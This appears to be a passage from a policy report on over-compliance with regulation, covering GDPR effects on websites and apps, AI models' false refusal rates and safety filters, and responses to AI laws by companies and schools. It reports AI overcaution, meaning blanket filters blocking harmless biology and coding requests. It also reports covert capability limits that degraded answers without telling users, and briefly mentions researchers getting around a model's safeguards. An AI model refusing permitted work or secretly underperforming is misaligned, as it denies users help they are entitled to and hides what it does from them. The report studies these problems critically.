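Tracking fell at first, then rose again on European sites after several months. The sites with the strongest and longest-lasting responses were mostly those with few European visitors, which had little to lose. Sites that depended on Europeans either made no measurable change, sometimes citing legitimate interests, or found ways to resume collecting data. According to *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), foreign sites with many European users have the most reason to follow the law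 for everyone, because running two versions is hardly worth the trouble, while American businesses with few European contacts have little reason to comply.

The American sites also had to follow the GDPR for their European visitors, so the comparison would miss any harm the law did equally to both groups. It seems unlikely to have missed a large effect, because European visitors made up a much smaller share of the American sites' traffic. The number of new pages is also a poor measure of quality, since a publisher that replaces an investigation with three short items would appear more productive.

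The evidence on apps looks much worse for the law. Janßen and colleagues collected data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by about 32% during 2018. The rate of new app releases fell by 47%. The researchers argued that some of the apps that were never released would have become popular, since developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

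Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps must meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. This was the largest clear-out in the Play Store's ten years. The timing fits this explanation better than it fits the GDPR. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law applied, and another half a million by the end of April. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law seems unlikely to have driven out a third of the world's Android apps.

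The Oxford reply seriously weakens the claim about apps that left. It has less effect on the claim about apps that never arrived, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps each quarter had also roughly halved in Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's clear-out can't explain. Something else affecting both stores might explain it, since the fall began before the GDPR took effect and the researchers had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. But they expected an early fall, because developers who know that a costly law is coming have less reason to start work on an app.

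In an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Asked what made compliance difficult, 85% named administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the details. One developer had removed several small apps "to minimize the risk", blaming an uncertain legal situation. That developer was probably over-complying, but a developer who could not afford a data protection officer may have read the law correctly. The survey missed developers who had already gone out of business, so it may understate the losses.

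### When staying meant breaking the rules

Many sites also did less than the GDPR required. Grossman and colleagues studied cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking, on a sample of sites. They sorted the banners by design and checked each design against court rulings and regulators' guidance. When they visited European sites from Paris, 45% of the banners fully complied and 26% clearly did not, usually because visitors could not refuse tracking as easily as accept it. The rest used designs on which regulators had given no firm answer.

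Many companies were testing the limits of the law. The "accept" button stood out more than the others on 38% of the compliant banners that offered a real choice. About 14% of the European sites showed American visitors a different banner or none at all, although the law protects those visitors too. A company that feared the GDPR as much as some local newspapers did would be unlikely to take such risks for a little more advertising revenue. European publishers depended on their European readers, which gave them a strong reason to seek the least costly reading of the law.

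Websites did respond when a court or regulator clarified what the rules required. In 2019, about half of the consent banners that researchers examined had pre-ticked boxes accepting tracking. The EU's highest court ruled that year that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent, and by 2022 fewer than 2% of banners had one. In a sample of German sites, the share of banners with "accept" and "reject" buttons side by side rose from 15% to 48% between 2021 and 2022. Around that time, France's regulator fined Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it.

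The law seems to have reduced tracking, despite the many defective banners. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular sites behaved when visited from different countries. The sites made about half as many connections to tracking companies when the visitor was in the EU. Any judgement on the exits and missing apps has to weigh them against this benefit.

A different part of the GDPR, its limits on sending personal data out of the EU, affected medical researchers. A foreign recipient can usually accept the data by signing standard contract terms, but US federal agencies could not agree to terms that would have made them answerable to European courts and regulators. In 2018 a Finnish public health institute stopped sending data to the US National Institutes of Health for a long-running study of type 2 diabetes. The institute had little choice about the contract. It might have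 relied on an exception in the law, such as patients' explicit consent, but regulators had interpreted the exceptions narrowly. Most of the resulting delay seems to have come from obeying the rule.

### The doorbells of Vienna

In 2018, a tenant complained to Wiener Wohnen, which runs Vienna's council housing, that his name was on his doorbell. The landlord announced that it would replace the names on all its doorbells with flat numbers by the end of the year. *FAQs zum Thema „Namensschilder bei Klingelanlagen und Datenschutz“*, a guide from the Austrian property industry association ÖVI, explained that the plan was based on a city department's view of the GDPR and did not bind other landlords.

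The worry spread to Germany, where a landlords' association warned of fines in the millions, according to the retail research institute IFH Köln (2018). On 18 October the European Commission answered that the GDPR did not regulate names on doors or letterboxes and did not require anyone to remove them. Germany's federal data protection commissioner had also said that a doorbell plate was not automated data processing. Bavaria's regulator called Vienna's plan nonsensical in *Klingelschild und Datenschutz* (Bayerisches Landesamt für Datenschutzaufsicht, 2018).

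But Thuringia's regulator, the TLfDI, thought the law did apply. It accepted that a row of doorbells was not the kind of filing system the GDPR covers. However, landlords usually take the names from their tenant files, and the regulator reasoned that putting them on the doorbells made data from those files public. IFH Köln reported that the regulator wanted landlords to get tenants' consent.

Even if Thuringia was right that the law applied, landlords did not have to take down every name. The German parliament's petitions committee (Petitionsausschuss des Bundestages) held that the landlord's interests should be weighed against the tenant's. Names on doorbells are customary in Germany, and a tenant with a special reason, such as a violent former partner, can object. On that view, the Viennese landlord could have met the complaint by removing one name, but it preferred a uniform solution,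 according to ÖVI's *Namensschilder bei Gegensprechanlage in Wohnhausanlagen*. A single policy for every building spared it from judging each objection, but visitors and delivery drivers would have to know the flat number.

The Commission's statement did not fully protect landlords in Thuringia either. Independent data protection authorities judge each case, as the petitions committee noted, and Thuringia's had taken the stricter view.

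## How often do AI models refuse harmless requests, and why?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, chose a blanket rule much like the Viennese landlord's when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A filter sent almost every biology question, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but that refining the filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

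Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the next version, reports that Fable 5 without its filters refused only about one in 10,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A false refusal rate therefore means little unless we know whether it describes the model alone or the product people use.

### How researchers count needless refusals

The best-known early test, XSTest, dates from 2023. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes it as pairing harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer, with similar questions that a model should refuse. A model that refuses both questions in a pair is probably reacting to the alarming word. The test includes the harmful questions because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

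OR-Bench followed in 2024 with harmless requests that look dangerous. Researchers still use both tests, although *XSTest* (2023) warned that its own questions could expose a weakness but not prove that a model had none. The questions were short, simple and in English, and none was part of a conversation. Tiny changes in wording sometimes changed whether a model refused.

A false refusal rate depends on how refusals are identified. The simplest method checks whether an answer opens with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used a version of this method on 913 of the hardest OR-Bench prompts and reported a rate of 1.33% for one model and 1.86% for another, a difference of about five prompts. The method counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then helps, and it can miss a refusal that opens politely but never answers the request.

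Many researchers now use another AI model to grade the answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to decide whether each answer was an "unwarranted denial" of a request that sounded harmful but wasn't. Model graders can be biased too, so Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used two graders from different developers. The two gave very similar measurements of needless refusals but often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

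A grader can't settle whether the request was harmless. *CourtGuard* traces most disagreements over XSTest to a narrow band of prompts that are safe but sensitive, such as questions about a person whose details may be either public or private. Companies face the same problem with their own filters. Anthropic's security filter for Fable 5.1 blocks requests to look for weaknesses in compiled software, the machine-readable form in which most programs are distributed. Attackers often work this way because they lack the source code, but Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to do it. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use the filter "is not intended to block", so an innocent researcher's blocked request to do this work doesn't count as one.

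### What the 2026 figures show

Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and collected more than 7 million answers. The models are mostly smaller and older than those the leading companies now sell. The table gives the OR-Bench results for five of them.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
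| DeepSeek-R1-7B | China | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | China | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | United Arab Emirates | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | United States | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | India | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer. Across all 21 models, the correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful ones was −0.03, which is practically zero. Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless requests but gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both measures.

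These rates greatly overstate how often people get a needless refusal, because OR-Bench consists of requests chosen to look dangerous. If one request in a hundred looked dangerous in this way, and a model refused 11% of those and none of the others, its users would see about one needless refusal in every 900 requests.

The leading companies' own tests give much lower figures. Anthropic wrote harmful and harmless prompts in seven languages on 16 subjects that its usage policy covers. It tested each model with the filters off, first alone and then with the *system prompt*, the written instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer website, Claude.ai.

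| Model | Harmless refused, alone | Harmless refused, with system prompt | Harmful assisted, alone | Harmful assisted, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |

The system prompt made every model refuse more harmless requests and help with fewer harmful ones. For Fable 5.1 this looks worthwhile, since it refused about one more in every 300 harmless requests, while harmful help fell more than tenfold. Anthropic graded answers to the harmful prompts strictly, and many of those it marked down actively discouraged drug use. The result also shows that a deployer's instructions can greatly change how a model responds. An education company that adds overly cautious instructions could make a model refuse far more often than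 its developer reports.

With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0.17% of harmless requests about child safety and 0.45% of those about suicide and self-harm. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the two rates really differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) implies false refusal rates in biology of about 8.3% for GPT-5.5, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.2% for Astra. These figures also cover the model alone. OpenAI called the increase from Sol to Astra a slight regression and accepted it because Astra handled dangerous requests much better. The score for safe answers to the most severe prompts rose from 0.943 to 0.998. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses legitimate requests in general less often than its predecessors.

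Google publishes only the change from one model to the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a rate of unjustified refusals 0.84 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash's. Its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports a rise of 0.25 points over the model before that. The company calls its refusals low, but readers can't tell whether the latest rise was from 0.1% to 0.94% or from 10% to 10.84%. We can't rank the three companies on their figures, because each wrote its own prompts and decided what was harmless.

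### Training and surface cues

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding it when it does. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how, as training raises the refusal rate for harmful requests, the model also refuses more of the harmless requests that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. If training penalises a harmful answer heavily and a needless refusal hardly at all, refusing becomes the better choice whenever a request is in doubt. The school secretary in the earlier example faced the same imbalance in penalties, though a model can behave as she did without feeling fear.

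In security tests for its coding product, Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

That is compatible with the near-zero correlation Hasan and Biswas found across models. Making any one model more cautious blocks more harmful answers and more harmless ones. But models also differ in how well they tell the two apart, so a better model can give fewer harmful answers and also refuse fewer harmless requests. Astra refused fewer harmless biology questions than GPT-5.5 and was also safer on dangerous ones, though it did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the harmless questions.

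Hasan and Biswas found that refusal patterns stayed fairly stable across versions and sizes within a model family, which suggests to them that safety training matters more than size or architecture. They compared only a few versions in each family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

Models that refuse too much often seem to react to single words. Llama-3-8B refused to help someone create a debate website focused on freedom of speech. When another user said they were proud to be Jewish, it replied that it could not give a response that might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. A model that treats a group's name as a warning sign makes it harder for members of that group to talk about themselves. These are older models, and Anthropic's near-zero rates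 suggest that developers can largely prevent these refusals through training.

### Filters around the model

A filter, or *classifier*, is a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. It can block a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

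When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely by subject. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that when the firm Artificial Analysis tested the model, about 8% of tasks went to an older model instead, mostly science questions. Another testing firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when it included the older model's answers and 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a failure.

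If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose a filter receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others, it will block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | About 5,000 |
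| Let through | 5 | About 994,900 |

The filter blocks about 5,095 requests, and about 98% of those are harmless. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* its false refusal rate, the harmless share of everything it blocks is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]

Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, it would still block the 5,000 harmless ones, so the harmless share of blocked requests would barely change. To bring that share down to half, the filter would have to wrongly block no more than about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

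A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would hide this problem. Given 100 of each, the same filter would block 95 harmful prompts and an average of 0.5 harmless ones. The filter would also make fewer of its blocks in error in a narrow field where misuse was common. If one request in a hundred were harmful, only about a third of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

The filter stops one harmful request for every 53 harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 53 times as bad as a needless block, so the 98% figure doesn't show that the filter is too strict. The harm could easily be that bad for requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it almost certainly isn't for requests about how to get out of paying a parking fine.

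The harm from a needless block also depends on what happens next. When Fable 5 passes a question to an older model, the user still gets an answer, often a good one. OpenAI's users can lose more. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt long-running tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but for companies that connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

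### Company policy

Some refusals result from a company's decisions about whom to serve and what to permit. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter setting for security questions and applies it to accounts it considers high-risk, so one user may get an answer that another does not. It also sets tighter limits on some subjects for users it believes are under 18, so an adult mistaken for a minor could get a refusal meant for minors.

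Other limits protect the company's position as well as the public. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from Fable 5's original system card. Anthropic had limited how well Claude handled requests to help build advanced AI models, including requests to design the chips and software used for training. It was concerned about AI speeding up its own development, and it noted that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

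Users would not have known that the limits were affecting their answers, as Willison's title suggests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company backed away from the covert limits after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit would not show up in any false refusal rate, because the model still answers. To detect it, a grader would have to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been.

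### Attempts to refuse less

Since releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to give *safe completions*. Earlier models were trained to judge whether the user meant harm, then either answer fully or refuse. The newer training focuses on whether the answer is safe, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. If a student asks how a virus spreads between cells, the model doesn't have to guess who is asking. It can explain the general biology and leave out laboratory steps that would help someone make the virus more dangerous.

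Partial answers can still give away too much. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request and then discussed something close to it. In one test it declined to name a dose of a drug for injection, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. A doctor who treats addiction might consider that the right answer, but Anthropic's strict grading counted many such answers as harmful. Partial answers also make over-refusal harder to count, since a vague reply to a harmless question may help no more than a refusal.

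Anthropic has tried to change how its models weigh a refusal. Its January 2026 constitution, which it uses in training, describes the values it wants Claude to have. Under the constitution, being unhelpful has real downsides and isn't automatically safe. Anthropic's later models have low refusal rates, which is consistent with that aim. But Anthropic changed many other things between versions, so the rates don't establish how much the constitution contributed.

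The clearest improvement came from a more precise filter. After Fable 5's release, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology filter learns from, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the new filter had cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85% in its tests. Unless the new filter misses many requests that the old one was right to catch, most of the original hand-overs involved requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to another model, so Anthropic itself said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. (It offers vetted scientists looser limits.)

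A company can also check suspicious requests twice. A quick check examines Fable 5.1's internal activity in every conversation and sends anything related to security to a separate AI model for a closer look. In the example of a million requests, suppose a second check examined the 5,095 that the filter flagged, and blocked 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It would stop about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Harmless requests would fall from 98% to 53% of those blocked, and only five more harmful requests would get through. The gain would be smaller if the same misleading words fooled both checks.

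Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's security filter blocks significantly less defensive work, such as repairing known flaws, than Fable 5's did. It still triggers more often than the filter on the less capable Opus 5, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a model that could do more damage.

### What part does the law play?

None of these tests and system cards isolates the effect of law on refusals. Hasan and Biswas included models from several regions, but developers in different countries also use different training data, languages and safety methods. Their results give little sign that a developer's country determines how its models behave. DeepSeek and Qwen both come from China, yet on OR-Bench DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to harmful requests almost 200 times as often as Qwen's. Llama and Falcon come from countries with very different laws, yet they refused harmless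 requests at similar rates. But the comparison includes too few models to rule out an effect of law.

Anthropic justified blocking almost all biology questions by the danger that someone might use Fable 5 to develop a weapon, and cited no law that required it. Its security filters also seem to go further than its plan for complying with California's and the EU's AI rules required. That plan sets out two levels of risk from cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's underlying model fell into the lower level, but Anthropic wrote that it had "chosen to deploy additional mitigations" because the model did so well on tests of hacking skill.

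If these explanations are right, the extra refusals come mainly from the company's own judgement of the danger and would probably have happened without the law. By the three questions used for the honour roll, that is not over-compliance, though it may still be too much caution. But a company has good reason to cite public safety rather than lawsuits or bad headlines, and its staff may consider all three when they set a filter. The published explanations don't separate these motives.

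In one case, government pressure clearly contributed to a stricter filter. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on the model. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic concluded that weaker models could find the same flaws and that the researchers' work was routine defence. It still worked closely with the government to train a stricter filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

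The order restricted foreigners' access to the model and did not forbid Fable 5 from helping an American programmer fix a bug. Any harmless coding request that only the new filter blocked was therefore blocked because of the effort to satisfy the government, not the order itself. The government had made its concern about the safeguards known, though, so Anthropic had good reason to think that leaving them unchanged was risky. The order also can't explain the unusually wide safety margin that Fable 5 already had when it was released. Anthropic did not publish the filter's false refusal rate before and after the change, which would have shown how many more harmless requests it blocked because of the government's intervention.

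## How have companies and schools that use AI responded to the first AI safety laws?

The US government's order on Claude Fable 5 concerned one model and lasted less than three weeks. Legislatures have also passed lasting AI laws. Some govern what an AI system may do or say to its users. Others leave that to the developer but require it to assess the risks of its models, document them and report serious incidents. Withdrawals are more likely under the first kind of law, because the company has to change the product or stop offering it, while a developer can meet a reporting duty by hiring people to write reports.

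*U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how widely American states' laws differ on chatbots that resemble therapists or friends. The first four rows of the table cover those laws, and the last three cover the main reporting laws.

| Law | Main demand | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
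| Nevada, therapy | No chatbots built to deliver mental health care | $15,000 per violation | In force |
| Utah, therapy | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI and protect users' data | $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 in court | In force |
| New York, AI companions | Detect signs of self-harm, refer users to crisis help and remind them that they are talking to a machine | $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
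| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

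Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers that earn over $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. None of the three reporting laws requires models to refuse specific ordinary questions or places duties on a school or clinic that only uses a model. A duty to reduce risks could still lead a developer to tighten its filters.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers could sign to show they were meeting the AI Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If Meta was right, signing was over-compliance, but it may still have been worthwhile because it gave the companies a simpler way to prove they were obeying the law.

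### Therapy apps in Illinois

The Illinois law (Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*) defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, advertise it or offer it to the public, with or without AI. The law exempts self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. It has no mental-state requirement, so the state can fine a company that misjudged in good faith whether its product counted as therapy. The state must hold a hearing first, and the size of the fine depends on the harm and the circumstances.

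The company behind the app Ash immediately blocked users in Illinois (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*). It showed them a message saying that "misguided legislation" had banned the app and urging them to email their legislators. Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed available in Illinois but changed its website's description of the chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called parts of the law "very muddy". Other developers said they would change nothing until the law became clearer.

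Ash had called itself the "first AI designed for therapy", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). The law plainly forbade offering that to the public, so Ash had to change or leave. Its exit was over-compliance only if it could have stayed lawfully by rewording its advertising, as Earkick did. It is unclear whether rewording would have been enough, because the exemption covers "materials" and "resources", and a court could decide that a chatbot that talks someone through a panic attack is a service to improve their mental health, whatever the company calls it. If so, Earkick was under-complying. Ash may also have preferred a public protest to quietly changing its wording, since blocking users encouraged them to lobby for the company.

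The law is even less clear about general-purpose chatbots. AEI, a think tank, pointed out that many people use ChatGPT as a therapist, although OpenAI does not market it as one, and that the law gives little guidance on such cases.

As in Louisiana, some published summaries overstated the restrictions. Lopopolo wrote that the Illinois law forbids an AI system from reading a client's emotions, but the law's text applies that ban to licensed professionals who use AI, not to every app. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Tennessee, but the Tennessee law that Lopopolo described only bars chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. A developer that relied on these summaries might leave a state where it could legally operate.

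The law's actual text can also keep a promising treatment from patients. A team at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot in a randomised trial with people who had anxiety, depression or eating disorders. After eight weeks, those who used it had meaningfully milder symptoms than those who did not. A person monitored every conversation and stepped in if an answer was harmful or not based on evidence. Illinois bars licensed professionals from letting AI communicate directly with clients in a therapeutic way, so a clinic there could not offer Therabot as therapy even with that supervision. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, noted that Illinois had no clear way for a developer to show that an app was safe and effective.

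Whether this makes the law too broad depends on what lawmakers intended. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department that enforces the law, told Shastri that the goal was to ensure that only licensed therapists provided therapy. AEI added that the governor had also presented the law as protecting jobs. On either account, lawmakers meant to exclude products like Therabot, so people who disagree with that decision would need to seek a different law.

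### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, including celebrities, cartoon figures and self-described psychologists. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with these characters from 25 November. Until then it would limit teenagers' chats, starting at two hours a day, as Fortune (2025) reported. Teenagers could still use the service for other things, such as making videos and stories.

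No AI law seems to have required Character.AI to restrict minors. A year later, 40 attorneys general told a court that the company had done so voluntarily, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They complained that the restrictions were incomplete and that a future owner could reverse them. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, between the announcement and the cut-off. It required companies to respond to signs of self-harm and remind users that they were talking to a machine, but not to turn teenagers away.

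Lawsuits are a better explanation for Character.AI's decision to ban children from talking to its chatbots. In a 2024 wrongful death case, the plaintiffs alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn a child into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. More suits followed, and by September 2025 the Texas attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, were investigating. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. The American Bazaar reported that the company called the ban "the right thing to do given the questions that have been raised" about teenagers and AI.

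Even if fear of lawsuits drove the decision, the possible harm included a child's death, so Character.AI may have been moving towards Calfee and Craswell's best level of risk for society, not past it. To judge that, we would need to know how many teenagers the chats harmed and how many they helped, and nobody seems to have measured either.

In October 2026 Character.ai filed for bankruptcy and said it would close its platform if no suitable buyer came forward. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that high costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had left it short of cash. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) put more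 weight on the cost of running the business. The lawsuits probably made matters worse, but the company was losing so much money that it might have failed without them.

Leaving the states with new AI laws would not have protected Character.AI either, because Pennsylvania sued it in May 2026 under the state's old medical licensing law. An investigator posing as a patient had chatted with a character called "Emilie", which claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid.

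Larger companies can also try to influence the rules before they pass, and those that succeed have no need to withdraw. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempted some of their main products.

### Late launches in Europe

Europeans have waited months for several well-known AI products. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models cannot have required the three delays below, because all three products had reached the EU before those duties began in August 2025.

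| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law behind the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said the company had not given it enough information about privacy. The GDPR requires companies to assess risks before they use personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights, so at least part of the delay came from the law.

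In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to hold off training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta went further and withheld its whole assistant from Europe, saying that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product there. When it launched a limited version the following March, it said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data, so it could apparently have launched a similar version earlier. Meta may have been over-complying, or it may have been waiting for a better product or pressuring the regulator.

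Apple blamed the delay of Apple Intelligence on European iPhones on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their systems to rivals. Apple said the requirement could force it to compromise users' privacy and security. The Act's duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple let Europeans use Apple Intelligence on Macs from the start. This difference makes the law a more likely cause than weak European demand or a general fear of AI rules, but it does not show that the law required the delay. Apple was fighting the European Commission over other parts of the Act and had a reason to show customers what they could lose because of it.

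### Two school districts ban student AI

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts stopped most or all student use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Unlike some Louisiana schools, which retreated for fear of the law, the two districts mostly gave other reasons.

New York City's one-year ban covers nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. High schools can apply to use five approved tools under a teacher's supervision (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). At the announcement, Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems alongside their teachers. He said he had "yet to see a study" without AI company sponsorship that showed benefits for younger students (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To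 Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). He also mentioned children's privacy, but named no law that required a ban.

New York City Public Schools' written policy, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, justifies the ban on the grounds that generative AI can interfere with human contact and hands-on learning. It cites a state privacy law, Education Law 2-d, only to explain how the city checks software vendors. It also acknowledges that schools must by law provide any technology in a disabled student's official support plan, whatever the city decides about AI. That competing duty made the ban narrower.

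Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the city's teachers are still allowed to use AI, with caution, to plan lessons, write to parents and analyse student data. If the city had mainly feared breaking privacy law, it would probably have restricted its staff too.

Political pressure explains the ban better. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and changed course within months. In March 2026 it proposed guidance that left most student use to teachers' judgement. Parents protested, and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that more than half the City Council signed a letter calling for a halt to AI's expansion in classrooms. The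 policy could have swung from a ban to tolerance and back again without any change in the law.

The Los Angeles school district came closer to over-compliance, but the rule came from its own school board. In June 2026 the board voted unanimously to limit students' screen time. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators then barred all students from generative AI on district devices, acting on their own authority "in the spirit of complying" with the vote. Before that, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing lessons on responsible use, according to K-12 Dive.

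Some board members learned of the ban at a committee meeting in September. One of them, Nick Melvoin, had sponsored the original resolution to limit screen time. He did not object to the ban but said it "didn't really come from the board". The screen-time policy allowed students more time on devices as they got older, so a total ban on AI went beyond it.

It is less clear whether the administrators would have banned AI without the vote. Parents were already campaigning for a ban, and the district said it wanted time to review teaching uses and safeguards. State and federal officials do not appear to have forced the district to act. The California Department of Education had issued guidance favouring "thoughtful integration" of AI and reminded schools to follow privacy law. In August the US Department of Education called limits on school devices a local decision.

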